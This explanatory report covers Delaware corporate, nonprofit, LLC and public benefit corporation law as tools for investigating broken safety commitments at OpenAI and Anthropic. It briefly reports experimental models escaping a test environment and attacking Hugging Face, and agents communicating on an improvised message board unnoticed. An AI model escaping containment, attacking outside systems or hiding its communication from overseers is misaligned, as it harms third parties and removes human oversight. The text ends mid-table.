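# Legal tools for investigating governance breakdowns inside companies that build AI

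## Who controls an AI developer and what an investigation has to find out

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make safety commitments, which are promises about how they will develop or release AI. They promise, for example, to test a model before releasing it or to let a committee of directors stop a launch. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, alleging among other things that the company had misled the public about its safeguards.

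Most of the evidence in such a dispute is inside the company, in messages, minutes, test logs and the memories of staff. Outsiders need a legal right to obtain it, and who has that right depends on how the company is organised and where it made the promise.

### Boards, shareholders and members

OpenAI, like many US companies, is organized under Delaware law. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board of directors manages a corporation or directs those who do. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and a majority can usually remove them with or without cause. But shareholders do not run the business, so one who thinks a model is unsafe cannot overrule the decision to release it.

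A nonprofit corporation exists for a purpose and has no owners to pay profits to. It usually issues no shares, and the Delaware Code's *§ 114 Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2019) puts members in the place of shareholders. The Code's formation rules require the corporation's charter or bylaws to state who the members are. A nonprofit can define membership so narrowly that only its directors qualify, which leaves nobody outside the board with the rights a shareholder would have.

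OpenAI combines the two forms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In October 2025, this structure replaced a capped-profit company, in which investors could receive only a fixed multiple of their investment. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI made commitments and the state agreed not to object to the change. Under the agreement, only the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. But the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026, the *Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had opposed the restructuring, found that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University,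 was the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's.

Directors owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the organisation they serve. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains loyalty as acting in good faith for the corporation and keeping it within its charter and the law. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company has compliance policies and that managers follow them. Care means informing themselves before making decisions and critically reading what management gives them. Directors of a business corporation owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The memorandum describes directors of OpenAI's nonprofit as owing them to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. A director who sits on both boards therefore has two sets of interests to serve.

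### Who may sue, and on whose behalf

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court, and many people with a serious interest in AI safety lack it. A user or an independent researcher cannot ordinarily sue a director for failing in a duty to the company. Nor can they ordinarily sue to enforce a charitable trust, which is property that must serve a charitable purpose, because that power belongs mainly to the state's chief law officer, the attorney general. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, noted that the judge hearing a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had indicated that she could block OpenAI's restructuring if Musk had standing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have acted to block it without any doubt about their standing, but chose not to.

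Shareholders do have standing to bring some claims, either directly or derivatively. In a direct suit, a shareholder claims an injury to their own rights, such as being denied a vote. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors, and any recovery goes to the company. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Tooley et al. v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jennette, Inc. et al* (2004) made the distinction depend only on who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. If an AI developer's directors ignore warnings and the company pays heavy damages, the claim is derivative because the company suffered the harm. Its shares may lose value, but only because the company lost money.

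Whether a claim is direct or derivative matters because a derivative plaintiff must also put the complaint to the board before suing, keep the shares throughout the case and get the court's approval for any settlement. A claim about the board's authority can avoid these requirements. The Delaware Supreme Court cited an earlier case, *Grimes v. Donald*, in which a shareholder asked a court to declare certain employment agreements invalid, arguing that the board had abdicated its responsibility. The shareholder sought no damages for the company, and the suit counted as direct. A shareholder who argued that an AI developer's board had signed away its power to stop a release might also try to sue directly.

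### Technical failures and governance breakdowns

A technical failure is a fault in an AI system or its safeguards, while a governance breakdown is a failure in how a company makes or honours decisions. For example, a warning may never reach the person with authority to act on it, or managers may skip a review that the company's own rules require. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between technical control, where people can monitor, constrain or stop a system, and institutional control, where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. It also separates the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it, since an outside evaluator may have only the first.

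In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape was a technical failure. But OpenAI's responders had already linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to a timeline assembled by Not For Private Gain. If that advice bypassed someone whose job was to decide, or contradicted one of OpenAI's own rules, then governance broke down before the attack, but the public record does not show whether it did either.

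Governance breakdowns and technical failures can occur separately. A company that releases a model without a promised review has broken its commitment even if the model never harms anyone, and a well-run company can miss a flaw that nobody could have found. Engineers can use logs to reconstruct how a model escaped, but investigators need documents and testimony to find out who allowed a test to continue and what information they based that decision on. The people involved may not want to provide that evidence.

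### Safety commitments by legal force

How much a broken commitment matters legally depends on where the company made it. The forms below are listed roughly from most to least binding.

| Where the promise stands | Who can normally enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Shareholders with standing; in a nonprofit, mainly the attorney general | The board, with whatever approvals the charter and state law require |
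| Contract | The parties to it | The parties together |
| Agreement with a state | The attorney general who made it | The company and the attorney general together |
| Statutory duty | The official or person to whom the statute gives the claim | The legislature |
| Published policy | Nobody directly, unless a statute or another legal duty gives it force | The company alone |
| Public statement | Consumer-protection officials, if the statement misled people | The company alone, for the future |

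A corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document that creates it. OpenAI Group's charter has a clause requiring directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. Directors who disregard such a clause risk breaching the duty of loyalty. The "OpenAI Charter" is a separate, published statement of principles, including a promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The memorandum with California commits the company to publishing the OpenAI Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. Not For Private Gain reads this as an obligation to adopt those principles, which goes a little further than the wording.

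Contracts bind more tightly, but fewer people can enforce them. The memorandum called for a contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, giving the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions. Normally only the nonprofit and the company could sue to enforce it, and they share nearly all their directors. Outsiders also cannot tell how far the right extends, because as of September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interpreted "safety and security".

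The memorandum is an agreement with a state. It records the SSC's authority to halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it, sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes a requirement that, within a year, the nonprofit have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. A member of the public who believes OpenAI has broken these terms can complain to the attorney general, but is not a party to them and would struggle to sue.

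One advantage of a statute is that companies cannot amend it. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, though a statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue separately if the company retaliates against them for reporting dangers or violations.

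A published policy has little force on its own, since the company wrote it and can rewrite it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged the voluntary commitments of leading laboratories the weakest in institutional design. SB 53 gives a policy legal force by requiring a developer to follow its own framework, which also gives the developer a reason to word the framework carefully. OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement in May 2026, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain reads the new document as narrower. For instance, it omits the older one's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. Breaking that commitment would breach a published promise but not necessarily SB 53.

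Negligence law may give voluntary safety standards some of the legal force they otherwise lack. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that these standards can carry weight because courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common. This helps someone who can trace harm they suffered to the company, but it does little for an employee who wants to know, before any accident, whether a promised test took place.

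Public statements are the weakest form, though officials have found ways to use them. When several AI companies made safety pledges at the White House in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce them. The firm conceded that the wording gave the companies leeway. States have since taken similar theories to court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing and robust monitoring were misleading. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* describes a complaint alleging that the company falsely assured users ChatGPT was safe.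 These are allegations, and a claim of this type depends on showing that the company's conduct didn't match its words, which is harder when the promise was vague.

### The questions an investigation must answer

Whatever the tool, an inquiry into a broken safety commitment has to work through five questions:

1. What did the company promise?
2. Who had authority to decide?
3. What did those people know, and when?
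4. What did they decide?
5. Did the decision break a duty?

The promise means the exact text in force on the day, which may be hard to find. OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring. In September 2026 the framework still did not mention that OpenAI now consisted of a nonprofit and a company, or that the Safety and Security Committee could stop a deployment. Anyone asking who could have halted a test that summer would have found a fuller answer in OpenAI's agreement with California than in the framework.

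Authority is often unclear at other developers too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 developers and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. An investigator therefore has to look beyond the organisation chart to establish who actually made such decisions.

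Who knew what tends to be the hardest thing for an investigation to establish. A team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May 2026 but did not understand what it meant, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC. Directors do not automatically know what an engineer knows. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, so a director who never saw a warning is in a better position than one who read it and did nothing. But directors must make an effort to monitor the company. Minutes that don't mention safety could help or hurt them, depending on why the subject never came up.

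Letting something continue is also a decision, but it may leave no trace. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record each consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. Without such a record, an investigator must reconstruct the sequence of events from messages and interviews.

The last question is a legal one and cannot be settled by a bad outcome alone. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision, even one that later looks unwise, if the directors acted with due care and in good faith and a majority had no conflicting interest. A breach of the duty of care generally requires gross negligence, and a company's charter may free directors from paying damages for such a breach, though not for disloyalty. An argument that a launch was rash will therefore often fail. At OpenAI, evidence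 that directors weighed revenue in a safety decision would make a stronger case, because the charter forbids them to do so. That evidence would probably exist only in internal documents or directors' sworn testimony.

### Four families of tools

A shareholder can demand to inspect company records and ask a court to compel the company if it refuses. Shareholders, members or donors can also sue, and if the case gets far enough, it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Charity regulators and other state officials can require information, including through investigative subpoenas, which are orders for documents or testimony that can come before any lawsuit. In some countries a court can appoint independent investigators, as a Dutch court did with the chipmaker Nexperia. A company may also investigate itself, as OpenAI did after its board dismissed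 the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but then it normally controls how much the public learns.

Most legal tools achieve only one or two of three results: obtaining facts, deciding liability and changing who is in charge. An inspection of records produces documents but no ruling on whether anyone did wrong. A majority shareholder can remove directors without establishing any facts.

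A lawsuit can in principle find facts and decide liability, but it may end before the court has done both. Musk's case against OpenAI went to a three-week trial in 2026, with testimony from Altman and from former directors who had voted to dismiss him. As AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose. The trial did, however, produce testimony from Kolter that the SSC had twice formally requested the delay of a model.

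California's suit, by contrast, could end in a finding of liability without changing the board. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists binding orders, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant among the remedies, but not the removal of any director. The facts also remain in dispute. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages, while an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

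## Rights to information in a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and ran its business through a capped-profit company from March 2019 until October 2025. In those years, most people who might have wanted to investigate a broken safety commitment had weaker legal rights than a shareholder in an ordinary corporation. This was partly because OpenAI split control and profits among several entities, and partly because Delaware law lets such entities write many of their own rules.

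### OpenAI's entities from 2019 to 2025

The nonprofit's board controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC, a managing company the nonprofit wholly owned. In a limited liability company (LLC), the owners, called members, set most of the company's rules in a contract called the operating agreement.

The business was at first a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. A general partner runs a limited partnership, while limited partners have a financial stake but normally don't manage it. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees would be limited partners and that they all signed agreements putting the OpenAI Charter ahead of their financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. To check whether directors had followed the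 voting rule, an investigator would need the minutes of the vote and a record of each director's stake.

OpenAI later ran the capped-profit business through OpenAI Global, LLC. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a holding company that combined the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors owned most of it, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest. OpenAI's website called Microsoft a "minority owner" until December 2023, when OpenAI changed the wording to say that Microsoft had an interest in profits. The wording matters because the law gives information rights to members, and a right to a share of the profits does not necessarily make someone a member. Employees with profit units, which are rights to a share of future profits, might not be members either.

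The nonprofit had a legal right to control the company that did not depend on receiving most of its profits. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* discusses a tax filing in which OpenAI reported no "controlled entities", a term from the tax code. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a program on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, thought this probably meant that the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of the company's future profits.

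### How the profit cap worked

Each investor negotiated in advance a cap on their total share of the profits. For the first round the cap was 100 times the sum invested, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose someone invested $10 million in the first round. The most they could receive was 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. If their share came to $300 million, they would keep all of it. A hypothetical cap of 20 times would limit the return on the same investment to $200 million.

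The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. Below the cap, an investor gained from every extra dollar, as an ordinary shareholder would, so the cap alone did little to protect a safety review from commercial pressure. The cap also gave the nonprofit a claim on very large profits. But checking whether the company had honoured that claim would have required knowing each investor's multiple, contributions and past payouts, which the cap gave the public no right to see.

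The company also had no obligation to make a profit. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), one of the LLCs in OpenAI's structure, contained a prominent warning of this and allowed the company to spend all its cash on research. A member who never received a payout therefore could not assume that anyone had broken the agreement.

### How agreements can limit information and duties

Delaware gives the parties to an LLC or partnership agreement broad freedom. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 18-301. Admission of members* and *§ 17-301. Admission of limited partners*, the agreement can determine how someone becomes a member or limited partner. Members and limited partners have a default right to information, but the agreement can restrict that right, take away their votes, and remove the duties that managers would otherwise owe them.

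| Rule | LLC | Limited partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Default right to information | § 18-305(a) | § 17-305(a) |
| Managers or general partners may keep some information confidential | § 18-305(c) | § 17-305(b) |
| The agreement may restrict information rights | § 18-305(g) | § 17-305(f) |
| The agreement may remove voting rights | § 18-302(a) | § 17-302(f) |
| The agreement may eliminate fiduciary duties | § 18-1101(c) | § 17-1101(d) |

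By default, members have a right to information about the state of the business and its finances, tax returns, members' names and contributions, the operating agreement and other information that is "just and reasonable". A member must request the information in a written demand, for a purpose reasonably related to their interest in the company. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the member can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, to order disclosure. The operating agreement can extend the reply period to a maximum of 30 business days.

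The list does not include test results or board minutes. A member who wanted to know whether OpenAI had skipped a safety review would have had to argue that disclosure was just and reasonable, and could have obtained only information necessary and essential to the purpose of the demand. The manager could still have withheld trade secrets or information whose disclosure it believed in good faith could damage the company. It could probably have withheld logs from an unreleased model on these grounds.

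Members can also sign away the right altogether. In *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC*, Dena and Rick Bengson had sold their business for cash and units in an LLC and agreed to follow its operating agreement. When the LLC later sold a subsidiary, they asked for records to check whether they had received the right payout, and rejected the LLC's offer of a one-day inspection by an outside accounting firm. Eleven months after their formal demand, a Delaware magistrate denied their request, ruling that they had clearly waived their inspection rights in return for something of value (Gibbs, 2026).

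Gibbs noted legal and academic support for treating a shareholder's inspection right in a corporation as mandatory, but found that Delaware's LLC act gives more weight to freedom of contract. The decision is open to appeal. Gibbs also relied on the Bengsons being sophisticated parties who had negotiated the sale of their company. An engineer who received units with a standard job offer could argue that they had no such bargaining power. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler considered it unclear whether an investor in a limited partnership could give up the right entirely.

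The Delaware Code's *§ 18-1101. Construction and application of chapter and limited liability company agreement* lets an LLC agreement expand, restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties. The partnership act has a similar provision, which the legal database Casemine reproduces. An LLC agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which roughly means that one party can't use gaps in a contract to deprive another of what they bargained for. But this covenant is much narrower than a duty of care or loyalty. If an agreement eliminates those duties, a member who discovers that managers ignored safety warnings may have no claim against them.

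OpenAI used this freedom to put its mission first. In a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted a clause giving the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The group argued that the clause contractually aligned the company's duties with the nonprofit's. An investor would therefore have had a weak case if they complained that a safety delay had cost them money. If they thought the company had rushed a release, they could have cited the clause, but would still have needed evidence and a right to sue.

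The full operating agreement was not public when the group wrote its letter in May 2025. Outsiders could see that the mission came first, but they could not tell which information rights OpenAI's investors had given up.

### What each person could obtain

An **investor** who was a member or limited partner could use whatever information rights the agreement left them. At best, they would have had a right to the company's accounts, tax returns and operating agreement, and a weaker claim to its safety records. A large investor could negotiate for more. Fortune reported that Microsoft's 2019 partnership gave it extensive rights over OpenAI's work in exchange for computing power, and that Microsoft kept access to confidential research methods under the 2025 deal. Information about how a model was built could help Microsoft find a technical failure, but it would not necessarily show who had ignored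 a warning. Members of an LLC can sometimes also sue on its behalf.

An **employee with profit units** first had to establish whether the units made them a member. OpenAI's 2019 description of employees as limited partners suggests that they initially had the default rights, unless they waived them. But profit units do not always bring membership. In *Brothers v. Keypoint Intelligence, LLC*, another magistrate, Hume (2025), concluded that Mack Brothers, a former chief executive with a 4% interest in his company's profits, had no standing to inspect its records. Brothers had contributed no capital, and his employment documents gave him only economic rights. The company had put him on its list of members, but Hume found that the list only recorded who had a financial interest. Brothers had earlier declined to sign a revised agreement that would have made him a member with inspection rights.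 OpenAI's units may have had different terms, which an employee would have needed to check before making a demand.

A **nonprofit director** had much better access, at least when most of the board agreed. The board controlled the managing company, and § 18-305(b) lets a manager examine all the information available to members for a purpose reasonably related to its position. The board could also order staff to produce test logs or answer questions, without going to court. A director opposed by the rest of the board was in a weaker position. Delaware law lets individual directors inspect the records of the corporation they serve, but a separate company held most of the safety records, and the other directors could have resisted a request for them.

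People outside the nonprofit's board did not necessarily have any comparable right over it. Delaware's Section 220, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets members of corporations without shares demand books and records. But where only the directors are members, no outsider can make such a demand or bring a derivative suit as a member. Investing in the capped-profit company did not make anyone a member of the nonprofit, so investors had no right as members to see the minutes of the board that ultimately controlled their investment.

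A donor could obtain any information the terms of their gift promised, such as reports on how the nonprofit spent the money. One issue in Musk's case was whether a donor also had standing to sue.

An attorney general could investigate further than any other outsider. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the nonprofit's directors and charitable assets. Not For Private Gain argued that, because those directors fully controlled the company's management, the attorneys general could also ensure that the company did not subvert the mission. An investor's waiver of information rights would not have limited this authority, since the state was not a party to the operating agreement.

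A **member of the public** could read the OpenAI Charter and the nonprofit's tax filings, and ask an attorney general to investigate. After the board dismissed Altman, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wrote to California's attorney general, asking whether the for-profit company now effectively controlled the nonprofit. The group noted that California law lets the attorney general seek to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. But the attorney general decides whether to investigate, and filing a complaint does not entitle the complainant to see the evidence.

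### What the October 2025 conversion removed and kept

The conversion removed the profit caps. In a statement that Obsolete quoted, Altman argued that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate the development of artificial general intelligence, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new arrangement, in which everyone holds ordinary stock. At closing, the OpenAI Foundation had 26%, Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant (a right to acquire more shares later) that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

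In the earlier example, $4 billion of the investor's $5 billion share went to the nonprofit. Without a cap, the investor keeps the full $5 billion, and the Foundation gains only through its own shares and the warrant.

The nonprofit gave up managing the business directly, and the company's own directors now run it. The mission used to take priority over profit in every decision, but now does so only in matters of safety and security.

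Since the Foundation no longer manages the company, it needs other ways to get information. The conditions the attorneys general negotiated give it access to the company's models, staff and advanced research. They also require members of the Foundation's board to meet the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and senior figures from the company to do so every quarter. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed Not For Private Gain's letter, argued in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the Safety and Security Committee also needs its own independent staff.

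The conversion kept the nonprofit in control, at least formally, and left the SSC in place. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony about the SSC's requests to delay a model is some evidence to the contrary, but it emerged only the following year.

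## Rights to information and to sue in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation (PBC) gave its investors and employees a shareholder's right to demand books and records, which is harder to sign away than an LLC member's right to information. They also gained the right to sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public interest, which shareholders of an ordinary company can't do. Few shareholders of a large AI developer can meet the conditions for such a suit until the company lists its shares on a stock exchange, and even then they may struggle to win.

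### What the statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, sets the rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). The rest of that law also applies to a PBC except where these sections differ, so its shareholders keep the usual rights to inspect records and to sue on the company's behalf.

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such, including an artistic or educational benefit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit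 of humanity". A director could cite that purpose to justify either holding a model back or releasing it ahead of a less careful competitor.

Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The statute does not rank these or provide a method for weighing them. A board can therefore claim to have balanced them whether it delays a launch for another month of testing or launches on time with extra monitoring.

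At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement has to include:

- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards the board uses to measure progress;
- facts about the company's success, based on those standards;
- an assessment of that success.

Because the board chooses the objectives and standards, it largely decides how much the statement reveals. A developer whose objective was to complete every planned safety test before release would have to report how well it had done so, while one whose objective was to support safety research could list its publications. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this, and the PBC sections set no penalty for a vague statement. An investigator could still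 compare what the board told stockholders with internal documents.

Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties if a balancing decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, unless it would do so at an ordinary corporation. This matters at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, both co-founders, sit on the board. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the $83 a share that investors paid in November 2026, each stake was worth about $20 billion, though the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A shareholder who thought the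 Amodeis had rushed a launch could not prove a conflict from those stakes alone.

Money damages are even harder to get. Many charters free directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance the required interests is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter says otherwise. So even a shareholder who proved that the board had ignored public safety might recover nothing from the directors personally.

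Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider the people the company affects, but the PBC rules create no duty to those people. A company's PBC status therefore gives users and outside researchers no new right to sue.

### Bringing a section 367 suit

Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. A shareholder has to work through the following steps:

1. **Identify the claim.** The limit applies to any suit to enforce the balancing duty, whether direct or derivative. An earlier version, the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, so a shareholder could have argued that a direct suit needed no minimum stake. The current wording rules that out.
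2. **Count the plaintiffs' shares.** Several shareholders can combine their holdings. What matters is how much they own on the day they file.
3. **Apply the threshold.** At a private company, the plaintiffs need at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a company listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less.
4. **Meet the other conditions for a derivative suit, if it is one.** For example, the plaintiff must normally have owned shares when the conduct took place, so someone who buys stock after reading about a broken promise is too late to sue over it on the company's behalf.
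5. **Allege facts that defeat section 365(b).** The plaintiffs must give the court reason to think that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that their decision was one no sensible person would approve.

At a private company valued at $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion of stock. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each held more than a quarter of OpenAI Group, so either could have met the 2% threshold alone. An engineer with a few million dollars of shares would have needed thousands of colleagues, or one very large investor, to join in.

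Listing greatly lowers the stake needed to sue. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share, with trading on the Nasdaq due to start the next day. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Two percent would be $30 billion, more than any one co-founder's stake. Once the shares are listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, or 24,097 shares at $83. A hundred people with $20,000 each could sue together. If the price fell to $60 before they filed, their shares would be worth only about $1.4 million and they would need more plaintiffs.

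The 2% alternative helps shareholders only in small listed companies. At one worth $50 million, for example, a $1 million stake is enough. OpenAI's shareholders get the lower threshold only once its shares trade on an exchange. In June 2026, Axios expected OpenAI's registration statement to be public by the time Anthropic priced its IPO (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), but publishing the statement does not change the threshold.

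### The Drakes Landing decision

According to the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to soon, but there is little case law on their directors' duties. The fullest recent guidance comes from a dispute about student loans.

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had agreed with its lenders to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and was at risk of falling short. Two investment funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock offered another $20 million. In return, they could convert the debt into shares at far below the price in the company's last funding round. Converting it would raise their stake to nearly 85%.

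MPower's board appointed a committee of three directors with no personal interest in the deal to consider it. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for better offers. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. A group with nearly 30% of the stock, well above the 2% threshold for suing, then sued.

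In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), the judge dismissed the case. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, so the remaining question was whether it was informed. Cook reasoned that directors must balance three interests, so shareholders who call them uninformed must allege that they failed to inform themselves about all three. These shareholders had complained only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned their own financial interests. They also could not show that the decision was senseless, because that would have required the company to receive essentially nothing in return.

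The shareholders eventually argued that the committee had done no balancing, but only in a brief, not in their complaint. They said they lacked the records to support the claim. Cook had little sympathy, because they could have demanded the company's books and records before suing and had chosen not to.

A complaint about a rushed AI launch should therefore allege what the directors failed to find out, as well as offer evidence that the launch was dangerous. The allegations should cover the people the model might harm, the company's stated benefit and, if Cook's reasoning holds, the stockholders' own interests. Including the stockholders' interests is awkward for a plaintiff who objects that the board thought about little except money. Another judge might not require it if the plaintiff complains that directors ignored the public, since the shareholders in *Drakes Landing* had the opposite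 grievance.

Cook left open whether courts should examine the reasonableness of directors' balancing more closely when control of a PBC changes hands. It also left open whether a complete failure to attempt balancing could count as bad faith, though the court noted that section 365(c) would be an obstacle. The court did decide that suits against outsiders for helping directors breach their duties fail when section 365(b) protects the directors. An investor who pressed a board to release a model early would benefit from the same rule.

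The case also took almost a year, from August 2025 to July 2026, and ended before the plaintiffs had proved anything. They had asked the court to move faster, but it refused. A shareholder who wanted to stop the release of a model would need an urgent order, because a ruling a year later would come long after the launch.

### OpenAI's nonprofit control and mission clause

OpenAI Group has three safeguards that the PBC statute does not require: the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors through its Class N shares; the charter's mission-only clause for safety and security; and the authority of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require safety measures or halt a release.

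The charter clause might also let a shareholder avoid the limits on section 367 suits. If minutes showed that directors had weighed revenue in a safety decision, a shareholder could argue that the claim was about the charter and not the balancing duty, so neither the 2% threshold nor section 365(b) applied. OpenAI could reply that the clause only sets out how its directors must balance interests when safety is at stake. If a court agreed, the clause would still bind the directors, but almost nobody except the Foundation and the largest investors could sue over it while the company remained private.

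The OpenAI Foundation would be a natural plaintiff because it has a large stake and a duty to the mission. But most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would have to authorise a suit against themselves. Microsoft does not have this conflict, but it profits from OpenAI's products and might be reluctant to slow them down.

Shareholders have no obvious way to make the SSC use its powers. If the committee receives a worrying test result for a model but allows its release, California's attorney general can ask whether OpenAI has kept to its memorandum with the state. A shareholder would have to find a breach of duty by the company's own directors, who may never have seen the result. The committee's discretion is valuable if its members are well informed and willing to use it, but it doesn't give anyone else a right to have a release stopped.

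PBC status makes the mission clause easier to defend because the directors of a PBC already serve more than one interest. As Cook explained, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting stockholders in the long run. An investor could therefore attack a clause that made those directors disregard profit.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

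Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five trustees, with one seat vacant in October 2026, whom the company's arrangements are meant to keep free of any financial interest in it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as giving directors the accountability and incentives to balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit. The registration statement and Lichtenberg's article describe five classes of stock:

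| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
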